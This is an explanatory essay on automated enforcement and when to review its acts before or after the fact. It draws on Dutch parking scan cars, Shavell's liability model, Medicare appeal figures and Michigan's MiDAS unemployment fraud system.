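# Automated enforcement and review after the fact

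## What automated enforcement is, and what it means to review it before or after

In automated enforcement, a system detects a breach of a rule and imposes a consequence without a person approving that particular act. A common example is a roadside camera that measures a car's speed, reads its number plate and mails a ticket to the registered owner. Hofmann, in *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (2021), a paper on European public law, gives the speed camera as a rare example of a procedure that is automated in every phase. Other systems of this kind recover debts, block websites, suspend accounts, halt trading or fire on a target.

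In prior review, a person or body with the power to refuse an enforcement act finishes checking it before the consequence takes effect. After-the-fact review begins once the consequence has taken effect, and may be an appeal, an audit, an inquiry or a lawsuit. Under automated enforcement, people review an individual act only after the fact, if at all.

### From rule to correction

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has documented the steps between a rule and a remedy in paid parking in unusual detail. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) covers the camera cars, or scan cars, that at least forty municipalities use, and draws on answers from nine of those municipalities. The authority estimates that the cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million parking charges.

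The chain starts with a rule that drivers must pay to park or hold a permit, with exceptions for things such as loading. For detection, cameras photograph the parked car, and software reads the plate and looks it up in a national register of parking rights. If the register holds a valid right, the system deletes the photographs at once. Otherwise, they go forward for a decision. In the Netherlands, an enforcement officer, usually at a screen in an office, clicks to impose a charge or not. The consequence is a debt, with costs of up to €78.80 in 2025. Notice reaches the driver by post or through an online government mailbox, often days later, whereas a warden would have left a slip under the wiper the same day. The driver can challenge the charge by objecting to the municipality and, if that fails, by going to an administrative court. The last step, correction, can mean cancelling the charge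 or, separately, fixing whatever caused it.

Errors arise between the links as much as within them. The rule a machine applies may differ from the written rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement. In the parking case, the written rule exempts a driver who is unloading a van, but the software checks only whether the plate is in the register. A disabled driver's parking card is a piece of paper behind the windscreen and belongs to a person, so a register of plates does not normally contain it, and an officer looking at photographs can miss it.

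When notice of a charge arrives slowly, one mistake can repeat. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a driver who told the municipality about a new number plate but soon received nine charges and a wheel clamp, because the municipality had not stored the change properly. Each of the nine charges was a wrongful action, meaning a consequence that falls on someone who did not break the rule, or that the enforcer had no legal power to impose. A driver in this position must object to each charge separately. The study found that some errors recurred in the same form for years despite repeated objections, because municipalities cancelled the charges without fixing the cause.

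### What the human does

A person may approve each act, watch the system with power to stop it, or have no part in the act. These roles match three of the six forms of automated decision-making described in Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards's *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), an article on automated government in Britain. In the first, software recommends an outcome that a human can accept, alter or reject. In the second, it executes an outcome unless a human overrides it. In the third, it reaches a decision and carries it out with no human involvement. Only systems that need a person's approval for each act fall outside the definition of automated enforcement, since someone who watches an act without stopping it has not approved it.

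Strictly, Dutch parking charges fall just outside this definition, because an officer clicks on every one. But the click may be a weak check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that officers judge tens of images a minute, or about three seconds each at best. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that a signature only counts as authorisation if the person giving it has access to the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. The parking officer can refuse but often lacks relevant information, such as whether the driver was carrying boxes in and out of a shop. Some municipalities therefore send someone to look at the car, either in every case or when the photographs leave room for doubt.

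Even with this approval, the Dutch authority estimates that more than 10 per cent of the charges are wrong. Municipalities cancelled about 10 per cent of all charges after an objection, and the authority reasons that some drivers never object. The estimate is rough because a few municipalities also counted charges they had cancelled for other reasons. The data also allowed no comparison with wardens on foot, although the study's conclusion refers to a steep rise. Still, the estimate is enough to show that many wrongful charges can get through even when every charge is reviewed beforehand.

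A watcher, by contrast, needs time between the decision and its consequence, and a reason to look at one case among thousands. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, advises that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design, and that high-risk processing needs more formal and fail-safe arrangements. One way to direct a watcher's attention is a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that halts the process or calls in a person. Several Dutch municipalities have one. Some stop at one charge per car per day, and another alerts an employee at the third. A limit of five a day does little to protect a driver who has done nothing wrong, because fifteen charges can still pile up in three days.

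Some automated enforcement involves no meaningful human participation. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber for fully automated decisions about drivers. The law firm Cripps explains in *Uber's €825 million fine* (2026) that these included temporarily and permanently deactivating accounts, which cut drivers off from their income on the platform. In other cases, people take part but the algorithm's decision is final, as in the baseball system that *Inside Baseball* analyses.

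### The act and the system

A review can examine either the act, meaning one decision about one person or event, or the system, meaning the rule, software or device that produces all the decisions. Hofmann insists on this difference because software that translates a statute into individual outcomes works, in practice, like administrative rule-making, and the legal conditions for making a rule differ from those for applying it. Either review can happen before or after enforcement, which gives four kinds of review.

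| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Review of the act** | A warrant: a judge permits one search before the police carry it out | An appeal: a driver contests one charge |
| **Review of the system** | Type approval: a public body tests a model of device before anyone may use it for enforcement | A sample audit: an auditor checks randomly chosen past decisions, whether or not anyone complained |

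A speed camera can have passed type approval even though nobody checks any of its tickets before they go out. It would be wrong to call the camera unreviewed, but calling it reviewed would mislead a driver who assumed that someone had looked at the photograph. The same is true of most automated enforcement. People who complain that a system acts without prior review usually mean that nobody checks its individual acts, while those who defend it by saying that experts tested it beforehand are talking about the system itself, so both sides can be right.

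A prior test of the system is only as good as its choice of what to test. Plate readers are accurate, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that municipalities often take the reader's accuracy for that of the whole process. Its worked example starts from the averages of the nine municipalities: 1,000 scans lead to 11 charges, 2 objections and 1 cancellation. Suppose one more driver is wrongly charged and does not object. Two wrongful charges in 1,000 scans is an error rate of 0.2 per cent, which sounds excellent. The study prefers another measure, the false discovery rate:

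false discovery rate = wrongful charges ÷ (wrongful charges + correct charges)

On these numbers that is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. The study, which uses rounder national totals, gives 15 per cent. At 370 million scans a year, there would be about 750,000 wrongful charges. The result depends heavily on the assumption that there is a second wrongful charge in every thousand scans. With only the proven error, the rate would be 9 per cent.

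Appeals cannot show whether that assumption is true, because they reveal only the errors that somebody contests. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a municipality can learn about the rest only by sampling after the fact. By checking a sample of single acts, the auditor learns the system's error rate. Only one municipality reported having audited its scan cars both internally and externally. Prior review was also patchy. European data protection law generally requires a written risk assessment before a scan car goes into use, but several municipalities could not produce one.

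Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want compulsory impact assessments before the British government deploys an automated system, and audits of algorithms to inform the courts when someone challenges a decision. They argue that without such scrutiny, people often discover that a system has affected them only after something has gone wrong or a controversy has broken out.

### Accountability

Correcting an error does not by itself hold anyone to account for it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers ombudsmen,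 who often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The forum need not impose consequences, but unless they are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Publishing data is not enough either, since nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the looser sense in which the word praises an official's behaviour.

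By this definition, much after-the-fact review falls short. The Dutch scan-car study by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens questioned municipalities and criticised their practices, but it was not a compliance investigation and it withheld their names, so no particular municipality had to answer for its error rate. Uber did have to answer to the same authority. A driver's objection is also a weak forum, because the municipality judges its own charge. The authority found that six of the nine municipalities had outsourced both the parking checks and the handling of objections, in some places to the same firm. The administrative court is independent, but each driver's appeal brings it only one charge.

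On 9 April 2026 Schilder, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked ministers whether an estimated half a million wrongful charges a year pointed to a structural problem (*Vragen van het lid Schilder*, 2026). According to the interior ministry's memo on the reply, the minister answered that scan cars are a local matter and not for the cabinet to judge (Ministerie van BZK, *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten*, 2026). That leaves the question to forty or more municipal councils, each with its own contracts and figures.

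It is also difficult to identify who acted. A contractor may run the checks, a supplier may provide the plate reader, and an officer clicks to process the charge. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One solution is to hold the organisation to account as a single body. Dutch law does so here by treating the charge as the municipality's own decision, whoever issued it.

Accountability is mostly retrospective, since there has to be some conduct to explain. But Bovens points out that it also affects conduct in advance, because actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies to avoid one. A warden on foot may check the windscreen twice for fear of a complaint. A camera has no such fear, so under automated enforcement the prospect of a bad verdict has to influence the people who buy, configure and supervise the system. This effect also depends on errors reaching a forum, so a municipality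 that never samples its uncontested charges has little reason to worry about errors in them.

### Suspensive appeals and irreversible harm

A suspensive appeal delays the consequence until someone has decided the appeal. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an objection suspended payment in two of the nine Dutch municipalities in January 2025. In the other seven, drivers had to pay before their objection was decided, though a few of those municipalities changed their practice later that year. Payment was due within 14 to 30 days. The 14-day minimum comes from a 1990 tax collection law, which treats a charge as late collection of money the taxpayer already owed and so makes no allowance for mistaken detection. Members of parliament had thought the ten days in the original bill very short, even for a measure they expected to apply mainly to businesses. A traffic fine, which falls under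 a different statute, allows eight weeks for payment.

If enforcement isn't suspended while an objection is pending, the consequences keep growing. One of the large cities in the study may clamp a car once more than five charges are unpaid. The owner then has 24 hours to pay them all, plus €158 to remove the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. If the owner misses the deadline, the city tows the car, which costs another €461. By the study's estimate, a single day's charges could in theory become a €1,000 bill within three weeks.

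If payment of a fine is suspended until the municipality has ruled on the driver's appeal, the appeal serves much of the purpose of prior review. Drivers who miss the notice or give up on the procedure do not get this benefit, and people who did break the rule can appeal to gain time. Suspension also requires a consequence that can be delayed. When an account is disabled at the moment of decision, its owner has already lost something by the time an appeal arrives, which is one reason some legal systems require a hearing before certain losses.

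Irreversible harm is the part of a loss that a later correction or payment cannot undo. Its size matters a great deal when weighing a check beforehand against a remedy afterward. A refund undoes most of the harm of a wrongful parking charge, but it doesn't return the evening the driver spent objecting. It repairs much less if the driver fell behind on rent to pay for the clamp and lost the flat. If a platform wrongly closes a driver's account, the driver may later recover the account and the missing income but have already sold the car. When a weapon kills the wrong person, no part of the death can be reversed, and it is too late for an appeal to suspend the action.

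## How to weigh a check before against a remedy after

Economists compared control beforehand with payment afterwards, usually for accidents, long before governments automated enforcement. The state can require a factory to fit a safety device before it opens, or let the factory choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide which method works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for all of it, whether that party might never be sued, and what each method costs to administer.

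For an automated enforcer, appeals and lawsuits serve the same function as liability. Regulation in Shavell's sense is a standard that a firm must meet before it may operate, so it is closest to prior review of the system. It does not include having an official approve each of the firm's actions, which requires a separate calculation.

### Shavell's four factors

The mathematics is in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) that it will cause a harm of size h. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under liability, the firm minimises something else:

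x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the firm faces a suit if it does harm, and y is the value of its assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two totals are the same, and the firm takes the right amount of care without a regulator. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm takes too little care. Regulation, by contrast, fails because the regulator does not know each firm's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones.

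In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard required each to spend about $86 on care. Liability did better than this standard when firms had assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, and also at $70,000 and 65 per cent. At $60,000 and 50 per cent, the standard did better. In the first two cases it was best to use both methods, with the standard relaxed to $70 or $76, because the threat of liability led the more dangerous firms to spend more than the minimum anyway.

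An automated enforcer's knowledge seems to make it a good candidate for liability, because it has the logs and the complaint files and can find its own errors more easily than an outsider could. But it may never have looked for them, as the scarcity of audits among the Dutch municipalities suggests. In Shavell's extension of the model, firms that underestimate a risk take even less care under liability, and a better-informed regulator can make up for this by setting a standard. Only the driver knows some of the relevant facts, such as that the van was being unloaded. An appeal brings these out, but the enforcer could also learn them by writing to ask the driver before imposing the charge.

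A city or a large platform can usually afford to refund a fine. Ability to pay matters more when a small contractor runs the system or when someone loses their home or life. In the model, legal immunity or a contract term that caps damages has the same effect as low assets, because the enforcer never expects to pay all of h.

The main weakness of remedies after the fact is that whoever caused the harm may never be sued. Shavell gives three reasons why victims may not sue: the harm is hard to trace to its source, it appears only after a long time, or it is spread across so many victims that none finds legal action worthwhile. Wrongful parking charges fit the third reason closely, since a lawyer would cost more than the charge. The harm is also hard to trace if the notice leaves out which rule the software applied.

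Administrative cost favours a remedy after the fact. A liability system costs money only when harm occurs, whereas prior checks cost money even if every act turns out to be correct. This advantage is large when errors are rare. It is smaller when the prior check is a test of the whole system, because the enforcer can spread the cost of that test over millions of acts.

Shavell's model assumes that courts decide cases correctly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) drop that assumption in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. If courts make errors, lawsuits become unpredictable and discourage firms from useful activities, so it can be worthwhile to gather information about risk beforehand and set a standard. They argue that in some situations a firm that meets the standard should be free of liability altogether. For automated enforcement, that exemption would be a bad rule unless the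 standard covered the errors people suffer. If the standard covered only the accuracy of the plate reader, a city with an accurate reader could defeat every claim from drivers whose permits were missing from the register.

### When it pays to check every act

Prior review of every act pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss left after appeals > cost of one check

The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. "Loss left after appeals" is the average loss that remains from a wrongful action after successful appeals have repaired what they can.

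In an invented example, an enforcer carries out 100,000 actions a year, of which 2 per cent, or 2,000, are wrong. Of the people wronged, 10 per cent appeal, and 80 per cent of those win. Appeals therefore correct 160 errors and leave 1,840 standing. If the enforcer counted only successful appeals as errors, it would put its error rate at 0.16 per cent, less than a tenth of the true figure.

Suppose a person could check each action beforehand for 3 and would catch 75 per cent of the errors. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much each wrongful action costs its victim.

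| | Loss of 100 each | Loss of 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss left after appeals | 92 | 920 |
| Loss prevented per check | 1.38 | 13.80 |
| Loss prevented in a year | 138,000 | 1,380,000 |
| Cost of checks in a year | 300,000 | 300,000 |

The break-even point is a loss of about 217 per error. Below that, it is cheaper to let the errors happen, although the 1,840 people who bear them may not accept that as a justification. The result is sensitive to the appeal rate. If everyone wronged appealed and 80 per cent still won, only 400 errors would stand, and prior checks would not pay until each loss reached 1,000. The result is just as sensitive to the quality of the check. An officer who clicks through photographs and catches only 10 per cent of errors prevents an average loss of 1.84 per action even when each error costs 1,000, which is less than the check's cost of 3.

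An enforcer that counts only its own money will reach a different answer. The checks would cost it 300,000. They would spare it 120 of its 160 refunds, which at 1,000 each come to 120,000, and the cost of handling 150 of its 200 appeals. Unless each appeal cost at least 1,200 to handle, the enforcer would turn down a safeguard that saves the public 1,380,000. It pays for only 8 per cent of the harm it does (Shavell's q), so it takes care as if each error cost 80 instead of 1,000.

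The example assumes that a successful appeal undoes the whole loss, and that the check is equally good at catching errors people would have contested and errors they would not have. It also leaves out the harm from delaying the 98,000 correct actions, which could be serious if the system is stopping a fraud in progress.

A sample audit is much cheaper. At the same price of 3 per check, examining 1,000 randomly chosen actions costs 3,000. The sample would contain about 20 errors, of which the auditor would find about 15. That number would vary by chance, but it would fall between 8 and 23 in roughly 95 samples out of 100. If the true error rate were the 0.16 per cent that appeals suggest, the auditor would expect to find only about one. Even this small audit would therefore show that the enforcer had underestimated its error rate, and an auditor who knew that the check misses a quarter of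 errors could correct the estimate from 1.5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

The audit also shows where errors are concentrated. Suppose half of them fall among 10,000 actions that share a feature, such as a disabled driver's permit. The error rate in that group is 10 per cent, and each check there prevents an average loss of 6.90 even when an error costs only 100. Checking the group costs 30,000 and saves 69,000, while checking every action would lose money. Some Dutch municipalities make a similar choice by sending someone to look at the car only when the photographs leave doubt, but this helps only if the errors are concentrated in those cases.

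### One fault, many cases

Errors in automated enforcement cluster because software applies the same instructions to everyone, which is the consistency that supporters of automation praise. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets it wrong only in their own cases, and a colleague may get it right. Once a programmer writes that misreading into the code, it affects everyone whose facts trigger it until someone changes the code.

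*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a law review article on automated decisions by American agencies, describes how programmers building Colorado's benefits system changed more than nine hundred rules when translating them into code. The programmers may not have meant to make policy, but the altered rules decided who received food stamps and medical cover. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its medical benefits in six months.

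Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who has lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the street. The Colorado system decides that she is not homeless, which can reduce her food stamps. The caseworker may have entered the facts about her sister wrongly. Or the programmers may have excluded anyone who has stayed with relatives, although federal law allows such stays for up to ninety days. The decision may even have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. The system kept no record (an audit trail) of the facts and rules behind each decision, so neither she nor the caseworker could find out the reason. If she appealed and won, she would get her food stamps, but a faulty rule could stay in the code and affect the next applicant.

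An expert could find the fault by examining the system. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts decide what procedure the government owes a person by weighing that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost. Citron argues that courts applying this test would probably deny expert testimony because it is so expensive. The cost of deciphering the system is high and fixed, while the benefit adds up across all the decisions the system would otherwise get wrong.

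In the invented example, suppose that a single coding fault causes 1,000 of the 2,000 errors, that an expert would charge 60,000 to find it, and that each error costs its victim 100. In any one hearing, the choice is between spending 60,000 and losing 100, so a sensible judge refuses the expert. Over the year, though, removing the fault would prevent 92,000 in losses that appeals don't correct, and the same amount again the next year. The fault could therefore remain even if every judge weighed the costs correctly. Citron proposes moving part of the work from individual hearings to quality control, with officials investigating the system themselves.

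Another weakness of hearings, according to Citron, is that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, and someone who cannot reconstruct the calculation can do little to rebut that presumption. If so, some wrongful actions survive an appeal, and even the 80 per cent success rate in the example understates the share of appellants who had been wronged.

### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrast two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, which is like a sample audit, Congress examines some of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, which is like an appeals process, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that fire alarms are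 more efficient, and that a Congress that rarely patrols has not necessarily given up control.

In automated enforcement, alarms take few resources when nothing is wrong, and they can catch rare faults that a patrol would miss. If a fault affects 10 people in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 actions will include none of them about nine times in ten, but one persistent complainant could reveal the fault.

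But whether alarms are enough depends on who is there to sound them. An industry lobby that dislikes an agency's decision has lawyers who read the decision and know whom to call. A person fined by a machine may not realise that anything went wrong, and has at most one case to report. Someone must then put the reports together and repair the cause, which some Dutch municipalities failed to do for years even though the alarms had been sounded. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), which returned to the subject ten years after the first article, says that some scholars assume oversight is sufficient, while others equate delegation with abdication.

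In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) find shortcomings in both prior and after-the-fact review under American administrative law. They propose that an agency set aside a random group of cases for people to decide by hand, so that everyone can compare the results with the machine's. If the staff do not see the machine's answer, they cannot simply agree with it, as a reviewer in an ordinary audit may. This takes more work than an ordinary audit because people must decide each case from the beginning, and it relies on their decisions being a good standard.

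Someone outside the agency also needs to be able to see the comparison. Engstrom and Ho describe Sunnyvale, a California city famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it abandoned the overall measure.

### How few people appeal

American health insurance provides some of the best recent figures on how often people contest refusals. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people entitled to the public Medicare programme, and doctors often have to request the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of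 the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover all refusals, whether a person or a program made them, so they are only indirect evidence about automation, although insurers do use AI to review requests.

The invented rates of 10 and 80 per cent are therefore realistic for at least one large system. Successful appeals changed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 per cent of the total, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. A reversal does not always mean the insurer was wrong, since the first request may have lacked a document. It also cannot undo the patient's wait for treatment.

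KFF's later analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Appeals succeeded 67 per cent of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure is not directly comparable with the previous year's because the two cover different groups of insurers and types of request.

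Of the three programmes, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends failed appeals to an independent reviewer, which may help explain the gap between them. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives Medicare insurers a reason to consider the first appeal more carefully. If that is right, the prospect of outside review improves decisions even in cases that never reach the outside reviewer.

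KFF points out that the new data also have a gap, because insurers must publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number filed. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so an 80 per cent success rate on appeal does not mean that 80 per cent of refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal, which would push the success rate above the true error rate. But people who are very ill or confused by the paperwork may have excellent cases and never appeal. KFF's figures do not show which effect is larger. In the traditional, government-run Medicare programme in 2022, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 64 per cent of those appeals, whereas they appealed 20 per cent of refusals for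 ambulance transport and won 26 per cent. That would make sense if people appeal only the best cases when appeals are rare. Yet among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest success rate, 51 per cent.

If every Medicare Advantage appeal in 2024 was decided correctly, between 9 and 98 per cent of refusals were wrong. The rate was 9 per cent if all the unchallenged refusals were correct, and 98 per cent if all of them were wrong. A careful review of 1,000 randomly chosen refusals from the 3.6 million would narrow this range to about three percentage points either way. Appeal figures for suspended social media accounts leave a similar uncertainty.

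## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the right to a hearing first

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide that people had committed benefit fraud, impose penalties and collect the money. Often, no staff member looked at the case. The agency later reviewed its findings whether or not the accused person had appealed. The resulting error rate therefore includes people who never appealed, unlike the Medicare Advantage figures.

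Michigan was short of money when it commissioned MiDAS. As Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make fraud findings because they thought them too punitive.

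### From a flag to a seized tax refund

Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a 2020 ruling, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, in a lawsuit by five of the people accused. MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages employers had reported and flagged discrepancies. Other cases began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example because the worker had quit.

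The comparison produced errors. People claim benefits by the week, but MiDAS had wage totals for each quarter, so it divided the total evenly over 13 weeks, a practice called income spreading. Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged people's income. Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in her dissent from a later appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw. A woman collects benefits in January and earns $1,300 from a new job in March. Income spreading gives her $100 of earnings in every week of the quarter, so her January claims look false. One of the five plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, had a notice showing wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. Failed data imports also meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent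 Error Rate*.

After flagging a claimant, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact got a generic email telling them to check their online account, and the others got a letter at their last recorded address. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many claimants had stopped claiming benefits long before. They had no particular reason to check the account, and some had moved. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days to answer on paper.

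The form that Batchelder describes did not contain the word "fraud". One of its two questions asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, but answering "No" made no difference. The other asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. Answering "I needed the money" or that someone else had filed the claim led to a finding of fraud. Answering that they had not understood how to report earnings led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process, and no option let people say that they had qualified for the money.

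MiDAS's fixed rules, called logic trees, also treated an unanswered form as a deliberate lie. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from a failure to respond. Fraud requires intent, but Lawson found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then sent three notices, two of which had the same title and form number but different contents. The notices required repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Interest ran at 1 per cent a month, compounded daily. By Batchelder's method, $1,000 in benefits would become a debt of about $8,080 if MiDAS found them fraudulent four years later: the original $1,000, a $4,000 penalty and $3,080 in interest.

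The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the federal and state tax authorities divert the claimant's refunds. If that did not clear the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, drew benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not respond. A year later, MiDAS billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She learned the amount from her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

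### How often MiDAS was wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone, so the rate should not be applied to all 53,633. Staff had been involved to some degree in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed roughly half of those and reversed about 44 per cent, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Across both groups, the error rate was about 74 per cent for the cases reviewed by then.

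The staff may not be the reason the error rate was half as high in the cases they handled, because nobody assigned cases to people or software at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. Lawson also found that staff used the same logic trees as MiDAS when they made fraud findings. An employee who must record fraud whenever a form goes unanswered can do little to protect someone who never received the form.

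A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. If that was true, the agency was wrong to find intent and impose the $22,702 penalty that followed, but it could still have asked her to repay the overpayment.

The number of victims is also less certain than many accounts suggest. Carr writes that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives 40,000 as the number of people whose cases were under review, some of whom had committed fraud. Batchelder notes that the 93 per cent figure has since been questioned. She cites state evidence that MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings, and the plaintiffs'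 argument that at least half of them were wrong. Even that lower estimate amounts to more than 33,000 wrongful findings.

Some officials had warned of the problem early. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud. Lawson's later ruling, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened next. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September a Department of Labor official warned her that an automated system could not make such findings, and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut an allegation. She replied that her staff had found no rule against it. In November the department formally concluded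 that the practice had broken federal law.

The state made a wider count later, after Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review. In January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported. By August it had finished reviewing the cases and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

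### The right to a hearing before a loss

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Property includes wages, savings and benefits that the law entitles someone to. The state must usually give the person notice and some kind of hearing before taking their property.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare. New York City had been stopping payments before offering a full hearing. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting to prove the mistake. The city had to give its reasons, let recipients speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and have someone impartial decide.

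Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a full hearing beforehand. Its balancing test has three parts: the private interest; the risk of error and the value of more procedure; and the public interest, including cost. Disability payments did not depend on poverty, the decisions relied mostly on doctors' written reports, and George Eldridge would get back pay if he won later. *Mathews* therefore permits a prior check on paper, but the agency had sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion and reasons and offered him time to submit more evidence.

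For people accused by MiDAS, the private interest was larger than the benefits. A penalty of four times the overpayment could exceed everything a person had ever received from the agency. In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court had already required notice and a hearing before wages were garnished. Three of the four remaining plaintiffs in *Cahoo* went bankrupt, and Carr reports that other people lost homes and cars. Some of this harm was irreversible because back pay, which made Eldridge's wait tolerable, cannot undo a foreclosure.

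The risk of error was very high. When the agency later had people review the fully automated findings, they reversed 93 per cent, which suggests how useful another check could have been. They might have caught fewer errors beforehand, particularly if they had to follow the logic trees. But better procedures were available. CSG, the firm that had urged staff to find more fraud, also advised that MiDAS should only recommend a decision for an examiner to review. It suggested that the form should state clearly that it concerned fraud and give the sums involved. The agency adopted none of these suggestions.

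Michigan's review avoids a dispute that the parties had in *Mathews* over which error rate to use. The reversal rate in that case was 58.6 per cent for reconsidered decisions that people appealed and 3.3 per cent for all decisions.

On the public side, the state had an interest in recovering stolen money and saving staff time. The earlier formula for when to check every act shows that saving staff time was a weak reason to skip the check. Suppose an examiner would have caught only half of the errors, and each error left a loss of $1,000, far below the $6,962 that the agency demanded from Michelle Davison, the plaintiff with the smallest debt. With an error rate of 93 per cent, a check would have been worth making at any cost up to $465. Citron's objection that the *Mathews* test considers the value of only one hearing at a time matters less here, because the check was worthwhile even in a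 single case.

MIRS, a Michigan news service, reported that the unemployment agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. That growth would have made the system look beneficial in the agency's own accounts, but money from wrongful penalties is a transfer from the people accused, so it should not count as a public benefit in the *Mathews* test.

### When a remedy afterwards is enough

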